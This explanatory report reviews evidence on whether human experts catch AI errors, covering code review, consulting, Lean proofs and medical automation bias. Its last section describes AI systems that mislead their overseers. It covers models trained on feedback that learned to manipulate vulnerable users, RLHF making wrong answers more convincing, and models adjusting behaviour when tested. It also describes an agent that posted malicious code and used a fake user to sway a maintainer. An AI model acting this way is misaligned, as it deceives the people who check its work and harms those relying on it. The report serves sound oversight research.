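The total number of pull requests also grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, which implies that the number no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read carefully and approve without commenting, but the developers had much more to read and no more time.

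The company was not unusual in this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter and found that people reviewed AI-assisted ones less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted code and to 46% for other code, so the decline was not limited to AI-assisted work.

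### Why few reversals don't mean few missed faults

Despite the thinner review, He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. When a change causes trouble, developers can undo it with another pull request, called a revert. Reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests while output doubled.

It is tempting to conclude that the reviewers missed no more faults than before. But a fault leads to a revert only if several things happen:

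share reverted = share with a fault × share missed in review × share noticed later × share undone

Suppose 10% of changes have a fault, reviewers miss 30% of these, the company later notices half of the missed ones, and developers undo 40% of those it notices. Developers would then undo 0.6% of all changes because of missed faults. If the AI halves the share of changes with a fault but reviewers miss 60% of them instead of 30%, that figure is still 0.6%, even though reviewers are twice as likely to miss a fault.

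The last two terms can also hide faults. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never cause one identifiable failure. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but they could not tell whether the fixes were for old or new code. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

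The flat revert rate is also weak evidence about human reviewers, because an AI tool examined most of the changes. Such tools can miss bugs that require domain knowledge. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs planted in short programs. For bugs that require knowledge of a field's conventions to recognise, such as an insurance calculation that wrongly assumed every year has 365 days, detection by AI reviewers ranged from 0% to 100%. A human reviewer who knows insurance could catch that bug, but only by reading the code.

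### Consultants and a task chosen to mislead

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023) reports the clearest experiment outside medicine. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic business tasks, with or without GPT-4. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between what a model does well and what it does badly. On tasks inside that boundary, consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better work.

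The researchers designed one task to lie outside what GPT-4 could do reliably. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. About 84% of consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those who had also received a short introduction to using it.

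Unlike the trial of flawed ChatGPT advice in Pakistan, this experiment had a group without AI, so the drop measures the harm from using AI. Relative to the 84%, the consultants with AI gave between a sixth and almost a third fewer right answers. That loss is larger than in Küper's dermatology experiment and smaller than in Chanda's. The designs differ too much for a close comparison, but the consultants don't look any better than the doctors.

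Later models would probably solve that task, and AI can now do many more tasks than it could then, but it is still hard to recognise which ones it can't do. In a later study of consultants at the same firm, Randazzo and colleagues found that when people challenged GPT-4's output, it often responded with more arguments for its answer. Asking the AI to defend its advice is an easy check, but it can leave the person more convinced of a mistake.

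### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can check some AI work without relying on anyone's attention. They write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program tests whether each step follows from the ones before under fixed rules of logic. If any step fails, the program rejects the proof.

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the day after its release. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recorded that one of the independent checking programs had taken less than 28 minutes.

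People still had to make sure that the checking programs worked. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that researchers had found bugs in several of them earlier in the year. The communities therefore used several independently written programs, two of which come with a proof that they can't accept a false proof. Experts also had to confirm that the statement in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis, since a program will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. That statement is short enough for experts to study closely, however long the proof is.

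### Where medicine stands

These fields differ in how much effort it takes to check a claim, how soon errors become apparent, and who suffers the consequences, all of which could affect how many errors people catch. The table is a rough judgement because no study has compared the fields directly.

| Field | Cost of checking | When an error shows | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, whether a case exists | A minute or two | Often within weeks, if the other side or the judge looks | Lawyer and client |
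| Law, whether it supports the argument | Reading the decision | Perhaps never | Mostly the client |
| Software | Seconds with a good test, much longer by reading | Seconds to years | The company and its users |
| Consulting | Hours of fresh analysis | Months or years, if ever | The client |
| Medicine | Seconds for a misquoted test result, a scan or biopsy for some diagnoses | Minutes to years, often never | Mostly the patient |
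| Computer-checked proof | Computer time, once the proof is in Lean | Before anyone accepts the proof | Whoever has to repair the proof |

Easy checking and the threat of a personal penalty are clearly not enough to stop lawyers from citing invented cases. *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (Court News Ohio, 2026) reports that Ohio's highest court indefinitely suspended a lawyer on 24 November 2026 for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations. Lawyers have known since 2023 that courts punish this, but the number of incidents has kept rising.

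In medicine, some AI advice is much easier to check than other advice. A doctor can compare an AI's claim about a fever with the patient's chart as easily as a lawyer can look up a case, though the evidence from law suggests that many doctors won't do it every time. Judging whether the facts support the diagnosis is harder, like judging whether a court decision supports a legal argument, and may require a test that carries its own risks.

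Much of medicine is closer to consulting than to software in how quickly mistakes become visible. An unsafe dose of a drug that raises blood pressure may show on the monitor within minutes, but a missed cancer can take years to be discovered, and many patients recover whatever the doctor prescribes. Doctors therefore get few chances to learn which of the AI's recommendations they should have rejected.

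The patient suffers most of the harm from a medical error and usually can't check the advice. The doctor may face a lawsuit, but the experiments with mock jurors showed that this threat can discourage doctors from disagreeing with the AI as well as from being careless. Medicine also has no routine equivalent of the opposing lawyer, who gains by finding a false citation. Another doctor may read the record later, but the AI's mistake may by then appear as the first doctor's own conclusion.

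## What helps experts catch more errors?

Hospitals can train doctors, warn them, slow them down or have someone else check the same case, but they can't easily give doctors an opponent who gains by finding their mistakes. A useful remedy has to improve discrimination, the ability to tell wrong advice from right. Rejecting more wrong advice isn't necessarily an improvement, because doctors may also reject more good advice. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 of 100 recommendations, and a remedy makes doctors reject an extra 10% of both the wrong and the right ones. They would catch one more error and reject nine more good recommendations.

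### Training

Qazi's first trial showed that physicians with AI training could still be misled by flawed advice, but it had no untrained group, so it couldn't show whether the training helped.

In a teaching exercise described in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Their accuracy rose, but the chatbot alone could explain the gain, so the result doesn't show whether the lecture helped.

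There is somewhat better evidence that practice at checking helps. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, paid members of the public judged whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. Without AI help, they were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, when the pool of raters had more experience. Some of that gain may have come from weaker raters dropping out.

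### A traffic light beside the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi et al., June 2026) reports a trial of a warning cue. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the recommendations.

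One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. For this second group, each recommendation also came with a coloured light and a percentage, which was the average of three LLMs' confidence scores for that recommendation. Under the trial's registered plan, the light was red if this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange if it was in between.

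Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's first trial, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14.0 points, so the cues may have offset about half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over cases with flawed advice and cases with sound advice, and different combinations of effects could produce it. The cues may have raised scores by about 15 points when the advice was flawed and made no difference when it was sound. Or they may have made physicians warier of all advice, raising scores by 20 points when it was flawed and lowering them by 5 when it was sound. In a hospital where 10% of recommendations are wrong, the first combination would raise the average score by 1.5 points and the second would lower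 it by 2.5.

The light gives a second AI opinion, so it can only warn of errors that the rating models detect. The plan listed Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 as the raters, so the adviser was also rating its own advice. This probably mattered little in the trial, because the researchers had planted the errors themselves, and an LLM that can diagnose a case correctly will often give a low rating to a recommendation that someone has altered. But when ChatGPT makes its own mistake, it may well rate that mistake highly. The other two models may make the same mistake, and the physician would then see a reassuring colour beside a wrong diagnosis.

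LLMs share many errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Surprising events mislead every forecaster, so the correlation may be lower for diagnosis. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more similar among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

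### Thinking before looking

Another approach is to make people think about a case before they rely on the AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this on 199 laypeople. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation at once. Others had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button first. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient.

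| | No AI | Advice at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced reflection more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI's advice was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, and by subtraction, accuracy with right advice must have fallen from about 72% to 67%. Participants lost less accuracy when the advice was right than they gained when it was wrong, which suggests they became slightly better at telling the two apart. They also tended to dislike the designs that best protected them from wrong advice.

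Tests with clinicians have been less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but made it right on only nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants judged each recording before seeing the AI's verdict, and half saw the verdict first.

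In the last ten recordings, participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, and the others 65%. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it makes a large benefit seem unlikely. The first judgements had not become less accurate, so participants must have changed many right answers to wrong ones. Their confidence in those judgements fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves when the AI disagreed. If so, showing a model's test accuracy, as Qazi's team did, could backfire when the figure is high.

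Only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, even though it had been wrong ten times in a row and the researchers had paired the last ten sounds with pictures of other recordings as an extra clue.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forms of forced reflection did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The interventions worked least well for participants who didn't enjoy effortful thinking.

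Judging first seems to add only a little time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six participants who didn't follow the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds, which is a lot for a doctor with ten minutes per patient. Nearly all the physicians in both groups said they would use the system in their daily work, though people who volunteer for such a trial probably like AI already. Patients may prefer that the physician judge first. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants' aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician consulted it only after making an independent assessment.

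### Hiding advice that may be wrong

If doctors can't reliably reject wrong advice, the software could withhold it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none. An AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. For some clinicians, it withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to them. The table covers only decisions where the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld.

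| | No AI | Wrong prediction visible | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians seem to have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still shown drew attention away from the conditions whose predictions were withheld. For these patients, a missed treatment may be more dangerous than an unnecessary one.

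The filter behind these results was almost perfect because the researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and GPT-4o's stated confidence in Khanna's experiment would have been a poor basis for that estimate.

Hiding the verdict and showing only the evidence worked better in the study by Jain and colleagues. They used 280 sentences on which their AI fact-checker had low confidence, and compared raters who worked alone with raters who saw various parts of its output. When the AI's verdict was right, raters who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict gained more when it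 was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

Quotations without a verdict therefore helped laypeople tell true claims from false ones when checking facts. But in the later round, when the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the full output with a confidence score lowered their accuracy. Doctors may also respond differently. In Chanda's dermatology experiment, cited passages seemed to lead physicians towards wrong answers, but those passages were shown with the LLM's answer.

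Jain and colleagues also used the AI's confidence to decide which sentences people should judge. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. When people who could see the AI's evidence judged the 280 low-confidence sentences instead, accuracy rose to 91.3%. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard has proposed a similar division for radiology, according to the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. AI would read the high-confidence cases and doctors would read the rest, with AI help only when they are unsure.

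Such a system means that no person checks the AI's confident errors. Based on the published accuracies, the AI made about 236 errors in the full set, about 125 of them in sentences that no person checked. People can also add little when they are seldom right where the AI is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, and combining human and AI judgements by confidence raised accuracy by 0.4 points over the AI alone.

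### When a second check multiplies

A second reader can catch what the first one missed. If two doctors each miss 40% of an AI's errors, and one doctor's misses have nothing to do with the other's, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If they miss the same cases, both will miss 40%, and the second doctor adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for everything in between. For two readers who miss the same share *m*, it is:

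share both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated misses to 1 for identical ones.

| Correlation between misses | Share of errors both miss, if each misses 40% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 28% |
| 1 | 40% |

Two doctors who never speak to each other can still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of an AI's errors are easy to see and half are hard, and each doctor misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Each doctor then misses 40% of all errors. Together, they miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% of all errors.

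Five people who are each right 75% of the time would reach about 90% by majority vote if their errors were unrelated. But in the study by Jain and colleagues, majority votes based on an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence were right 80.6% of the time.

The check weakens further when the second reviewer sees the earlier opinions first. One physician in *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* described a system in which an assistant and a senior physician both review the findings, and saw it as a guard against relying entirely on AI. If the senior physician first reads the AI's diagnosis and the assistant's agreement with it, two sources appear to confirm what may be a single mistake. To keep the checks separate, the senior physician would need to judge the case without seeing either.

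A hospital also has to decide what happens when the two doctors disagree. The 16% figure applies only if one objection is enough to stop the advice. If each doctor also objects to 10% of correct advice, again independently, at least one of them will object to 19% of it. A third doctor could settle the disputed cases, but that would cost more.

A second opinion may do little to improve accuracy when the person who receives it still makes the final decision. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), 428 online workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of 20 reviews. Some also saw another worker's opinion. They accepted wrong AI advice less often than workers who saw only the AI's advice, but they also rejected right advice more often, and their accuracy was not significantly different. This happened even when the other worker agreed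 with the AI about three-quarters of the time.

An AI could be a much cheaper second reader, but choosing one from a different model family does not guarantee that its errors will be independent. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 open-weight models and inferred from their internal activity which claims each model treated as true. With one method, errors had a correlation of 0.26 in pairs from different families and 0.36 in pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models treated as true was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another method, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

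### Measuring vigilance with planted errors

A hospital can't know whether any of these remedies works on its own wards unless it knows how many errors its doctors miss. In airport security, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A hospital could similarly plant wrong recommendations among real ones and have the software reveal each planted error before the doctor's decision takes effect. Evans and colleagues' hundred extra mammograms have already shown that researchers can slip test cases into routine work.

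The results would also give an estimate of the real errors that doctors miss:

errors missed = errors caught × (1 − detection rate) / detection rate

If doctors catch 60% of the planted errors and report 30 real ones in a month, they have probably missed about 20 real errors. This estimate is too low if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones, which is likely when the people planting them choose obvious mistakes. Measuring a detection rate near 60% to within ten points either way requires about 92 planted errors. A department of 20 doctors who each receive one a week would have enough in five weeks, but measuring a single doctor at that pace would take almost two years.

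Planted errors might also keep doctors alert by making errors less rare. The evidence is indirect. In Wolfe's visual search experiments, bursts of frequent targets helped people find targets but also raised false alarms. Doctors might likewise catch more wrong advice partly by rejecting more advice overall, including correct advice.

Audits of real cases don't need artificial errors. A hospital can take a random sample of the AI recommendations its doctors accepted and check them against later test results or the opinion of a physician who hasn't seen the AI's advice. The choice of standard can affect the result, as the conflicting reviews of Penda's tool showed.

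A hospital can detect a failing AI before anyone knows the right answers by tracking how often doctors' first judgements disagree with it. Suppose a physician alone is right about 75% of heart recordings and errs independently of the AI. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the two will disagree on 30% of recordings. If the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, they will disagree on half, and if it falls to zero, on three-quarters. The participants in the study by Schlicker and colleagues seldom noticed such a decline, but a hospital that logged their first judgements could have seen the disagreements rise. Asking doctors to judge first may therefore help the hospital detect a failing AI even if it doesn't help the doctors resist its advice. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers should share this monitoring, since they can follow patterns across many patients.

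### Which remedies have the best evidence

The table ranks the remedies by how strong the evidence is that they help people catch wrong advice.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Does it improve discrimination? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Case-specific warning cue | Higher scores in one randomised trial with physicians | Probably, for errors the rating models recognise |
| 2. Evidence without a verdict | Higher accuracy among laypeople, until they had more practice | Yes, at first |
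| 3. Independent second reader | Majority votes by laypeople | Yes, if misses differ, but letting either reader block advice also rejects more right advice |
| 4. Withholding doubtful predictions | Partial recovery among clinicians, with a near-perfect filter | The filter does the sorting, and clinicians miss more treatments |
| 5. Judging first, or a delay | Better resistance among laypeople, none among clinicians | Slightly in laypeople, with no sign of it in clinicians |
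| 6. General AI training | Trained physicians still misled, with no untrained group | Unknown |
| 7. Planted errors and audits | Indirect evidence from visual search | Unknown, and feedback may only make people reject more |

The warning cue ranks first because physicians who saw it did better in a randomised comparison, but a second trial using errors that the models made themselves could easily lower its rank. Selective display ranks lower because of the results of its trial, which was larger. Planted errors and audits rank last as a way to improve detection, but a hospital that adopts any of the other six measures would still need them to find out whether its doctors were catching more errors or just rejecting more advice.

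## How much protection does a human check give against a subtly misaligned model?

Most of the errors described so far were accidents, or mistakes that researchers planted one case at a time. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims other than those its users and developers intend, could produce errors that follow a pattern across many cases. For example, an AI that favoured one company's drugs could, without recommending anything dangerous, suggest them whenever two drugs were about equally good, and sometimes when the other drug was slightly better. A doctor might approve every one of these prescriptions without noticing the pattern.

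### Why experts might be a strong safeguard

A doctor learned medicine from patients, teachers and books, not from the AI, and can examine the patient, which the AI usually can't. The doctor also makes the final decision, so bad advice harms nobody until a doctor acts on it. A misaligned model would therefore have to get past many doctors with different training, repeatedly, without any of them raising the alarm. Even a doctor who doesn't know the right answer may suspect that something is wrong and ask a colleague.

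Some evidence suggests that people catch errors that AI models miss. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI's plan was safe or whether an AI had lied. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right 62.5% of the time and an AI model was right 65.3% of the time, but they often erred on different questions. The people were right and the model was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and this share was relatively large for questions about deception by an AI. The errors of people and a model had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for two models from different companies.

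People who rely on a human check assume that an expert who checks the advice can see the error, that errors aren't mainly in areas where experts are weak, and that experts stop trusting an AI that keeps making errors. A misaligned model could undermine all three assumptions. The last is already doubtful for ordinary mistakes, since physicians in the fictitious drug trials still believed an AI's meaningless labels after seeing 60 outcomes.

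### Honest mistakes and directed errors

Unintentional mistakes vary in size, and some are so large that anyone would catch them. But a model that makes errors to further an aim succeeds only if the doctor accepts them, so an effective one would make errors that look reasonable.

Errors in the same direction also add up. Suppose a doctor accepts any suggested dose within 10% of the one they would have chosen. If an AI's doses are 10% too high about as often as they are 10% too low, the average over 1,000 patients is about right, but if they are always 10% too high, every patient gets too much. The doctor accepts every dose in both cases. The bias shows only in the total across patients, which a doctor treating one patient at a time never sees.

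The most damaging difference may be which cases the errors fall in. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and doctors catch 60% of its errors on average. They could be catching 70% of errors in five-sixths of cases but only 10% in the remaining sixth, perhaps because those patients have rare diseases or nobody ever learns how they fared. The table compares errors spread over all cases with errors that all fall in that last sixth.

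| | Errors spread evenly | Errors where checking is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 50 |
| Share caught | 60% | 10% |
| Caught | 30 | 5 |
| Reach the patient | 20 | 45 |
| Missed errors the hospital would estimate | 20 | About 3 |

The AI is 95% accurate in both columns, and the doctors are equally skilled and careful. The last row uses the formula for planted errors given earlier. A hospital that had measured a 60% detection rate with randomly planted errors would see its doctors catch only five real errors and conclude that the AI had made about eight in total. It would think the AI had improved, although the number of errors reaching patients had more than doubled.

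If bad behaviour earns a reward only where nobody objects, training can teach a model to confine it to those cases without the model planning to. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained LLMs on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the rest. An inspector who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have had a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Because the users were simulated and the models are now old, the experiment shows that such targeting is possible but not how common it is.

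### Physicians and a model instructed to do harm

Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested whether physicians would detect and resist harmful steering by an AI. The 225 physicians, from 42 countries, had expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. They made diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with an AI's help. Each physician unknowingly used the same model under two sets of instructions, one to steer them towards options that expert consensus had established as correct and one to steer them towards options it had established as harmful.

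| | Aligned instructions | Adversarial instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions, as a share of targeted decision points | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the adversarial AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

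The table compares harmful steering with good help, not with physicians working alone, so part of the fall in correct decisions may come from losing the good help, as in Qazi's trial. That loss is much less likely to explain the rise in harmful decisions from 2% to 49%, since specialists working alone in their own field would have to choose the harmful option about half the time.

The other 49 of the 190 did report something unusual, but they too made at least one harmful decision. They may have noticed too late, or thought it was an ordinary mistake. Physicians in Festor's simulation said they would stop most unsafe doses, but those errors were extreme.

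The 49% measures how vulnerable physicians are to a capable model that is trying to mislead them. It does not estimate what would happen in a hospital, which also depends on how likely a model is to try. A model that became misaligned through training might have aims that rarely affect a patient's treatment, or might pursue them clumsily. But it might also be harder to catch than one instructed to mislead at chosen points. If it interfered in only one case in 100, a doctor who consulted it 20 times a day would get about one bad recommendation in a five-day week, and the 99 sound ones would give the doctor good reason to trust it.

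### When approval is the reward

Whether a model would mislead people without being told to depends partly on how its developers train it. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the model to get higher predicted ratings. The model can get them by giving correct answers or by making wrong answers more convincing.

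The share of answers that raters approve is:

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × b

Here *c* is the share of answers that are right, *a* is the share of right answers that raters accept, and *b* is the share of wrong answers they accept. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Approval is then 60%. It would rise to 70% if the model gave right answers 75% of the time, or if it stayed at 50% but got raters to accept 60% of its wrong answers. A training process that measures only approval rewards both changes equally, and on a hard task it may be easier for the model to become more convincing than more accurate.

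Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed this in practice in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge the models' outputs from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers about the passages, with three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own test cases.

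| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, approval of all answers rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share that were correct barely changed. The judges put in no less effort, using the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the programs afterwards.

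The programming result resembles the example with 50 wrong recommendations. In a pilot study, the students had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, even its wrong programs could pass every test that a student wrote. The model had stopped making errors that simple tests catch but still made others. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than training in general. Rewarding correctness is practical for programs that a computer can test thoroughly, but many medical judgements have no such test.

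Wen and colleagues did not tell the models to deceive anyone, and nothing in the results implies that the models had an aim of their own. For the person checking, the effect is much the same as if the deception were deliberate, but the difference matters more to developers who test for deception. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its output is bad. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code on a certain cue, but did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. This was one method on one model, but it is a reason not to assume that a defence against a model told to mislead, like the one in Barrit's experiment, will also work against one that learned to mislead in training.

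Newer results support this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, and that all four kinds of misleading language the paper measured became more common. On political questions, for example, use of weasel words rose by about 10%.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) questions whether raters' preferences are stable enough to train on. In one experiment, people chose between texts, had their choices secretly swapped, and failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In a separate test, it took corrupting a sixth to a third of the preference labels to halve the training signal, and even then the standard measure of accuracy hardly changed. Developers who relied on that measure might not notice corrupted ratings.

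### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warned in lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him putting the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. One reason is that training rewards models for high approval scores rather than for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading.

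Christiano's example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Claude posted malicious code to a software project while pursuing an assigned challenge. To get past the project's human maintainer, the agent used a fake user to help persuade the maintainer that the code was acceptable.

The forecast is one expert's judgement, and it concerns systems far more capable than any in the medical experiments. Another of Christiano's points already applies to hospitals. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him saying that AI systems can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour to match what the evaluator seems to be looking for. A hospital that tested a model on 500 sample cases before buying it might therefore see only its best behaviour, and any worse behaviour would first appear when doctors used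 it.

In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that fixing these flaws and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control AI much more capable than humans.

### Reviewers with AI critics

One way to improve grading is to give the human reviewer an AI that looks for faults. OpenAI tested this with models trained to criticise code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that evaluators preferred the critics' comments to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases, and that the critics caught more bugs than paid reviewers. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

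However, the critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so they helped mainly by filtering out false alarms rather than by finding bugs the critic had missed.

Other kinds of assistance can make people worse at correcting an AI. In the study by Shi and colleagues, some people saw three possible answers from a model, each with a short reason, while others worked with a model that divided the question into parts and filled in the parts it was confident about.

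| | Alone | With three possible answers | With the question divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Right where the model was wrong | 36–37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. When questions had three possible answers, the number that people got right and the model got wrong fell from about 500 to about 280. People also became worse at recognising unsafe plans for an AI agent. Working alone, they identified 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% or 84.9% with assistance.

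When the model ranked a wrong answer first but had the right one elsewhere on its list of three, people who picked from the list chose the right one in only 11% of cases on one set of questions and 16% on another, even though they couldn't see which answer the model ranked first. The radiologists in Spitzer's study had similar trouble with a list of five diagnoses.

The participants were online workers, not experts in the subjects they judged. Shi and colleagues chose questions that models found hard, and they caution that the comparison doesn't prove that assistance caused the difference. An assistant that suggests answers also differs from a critic that only looks for faults. In a format closer to a debate, Jain and colleagues showed raters one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not. The raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than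 unaided raters, perhaps because they ignored both arguments.

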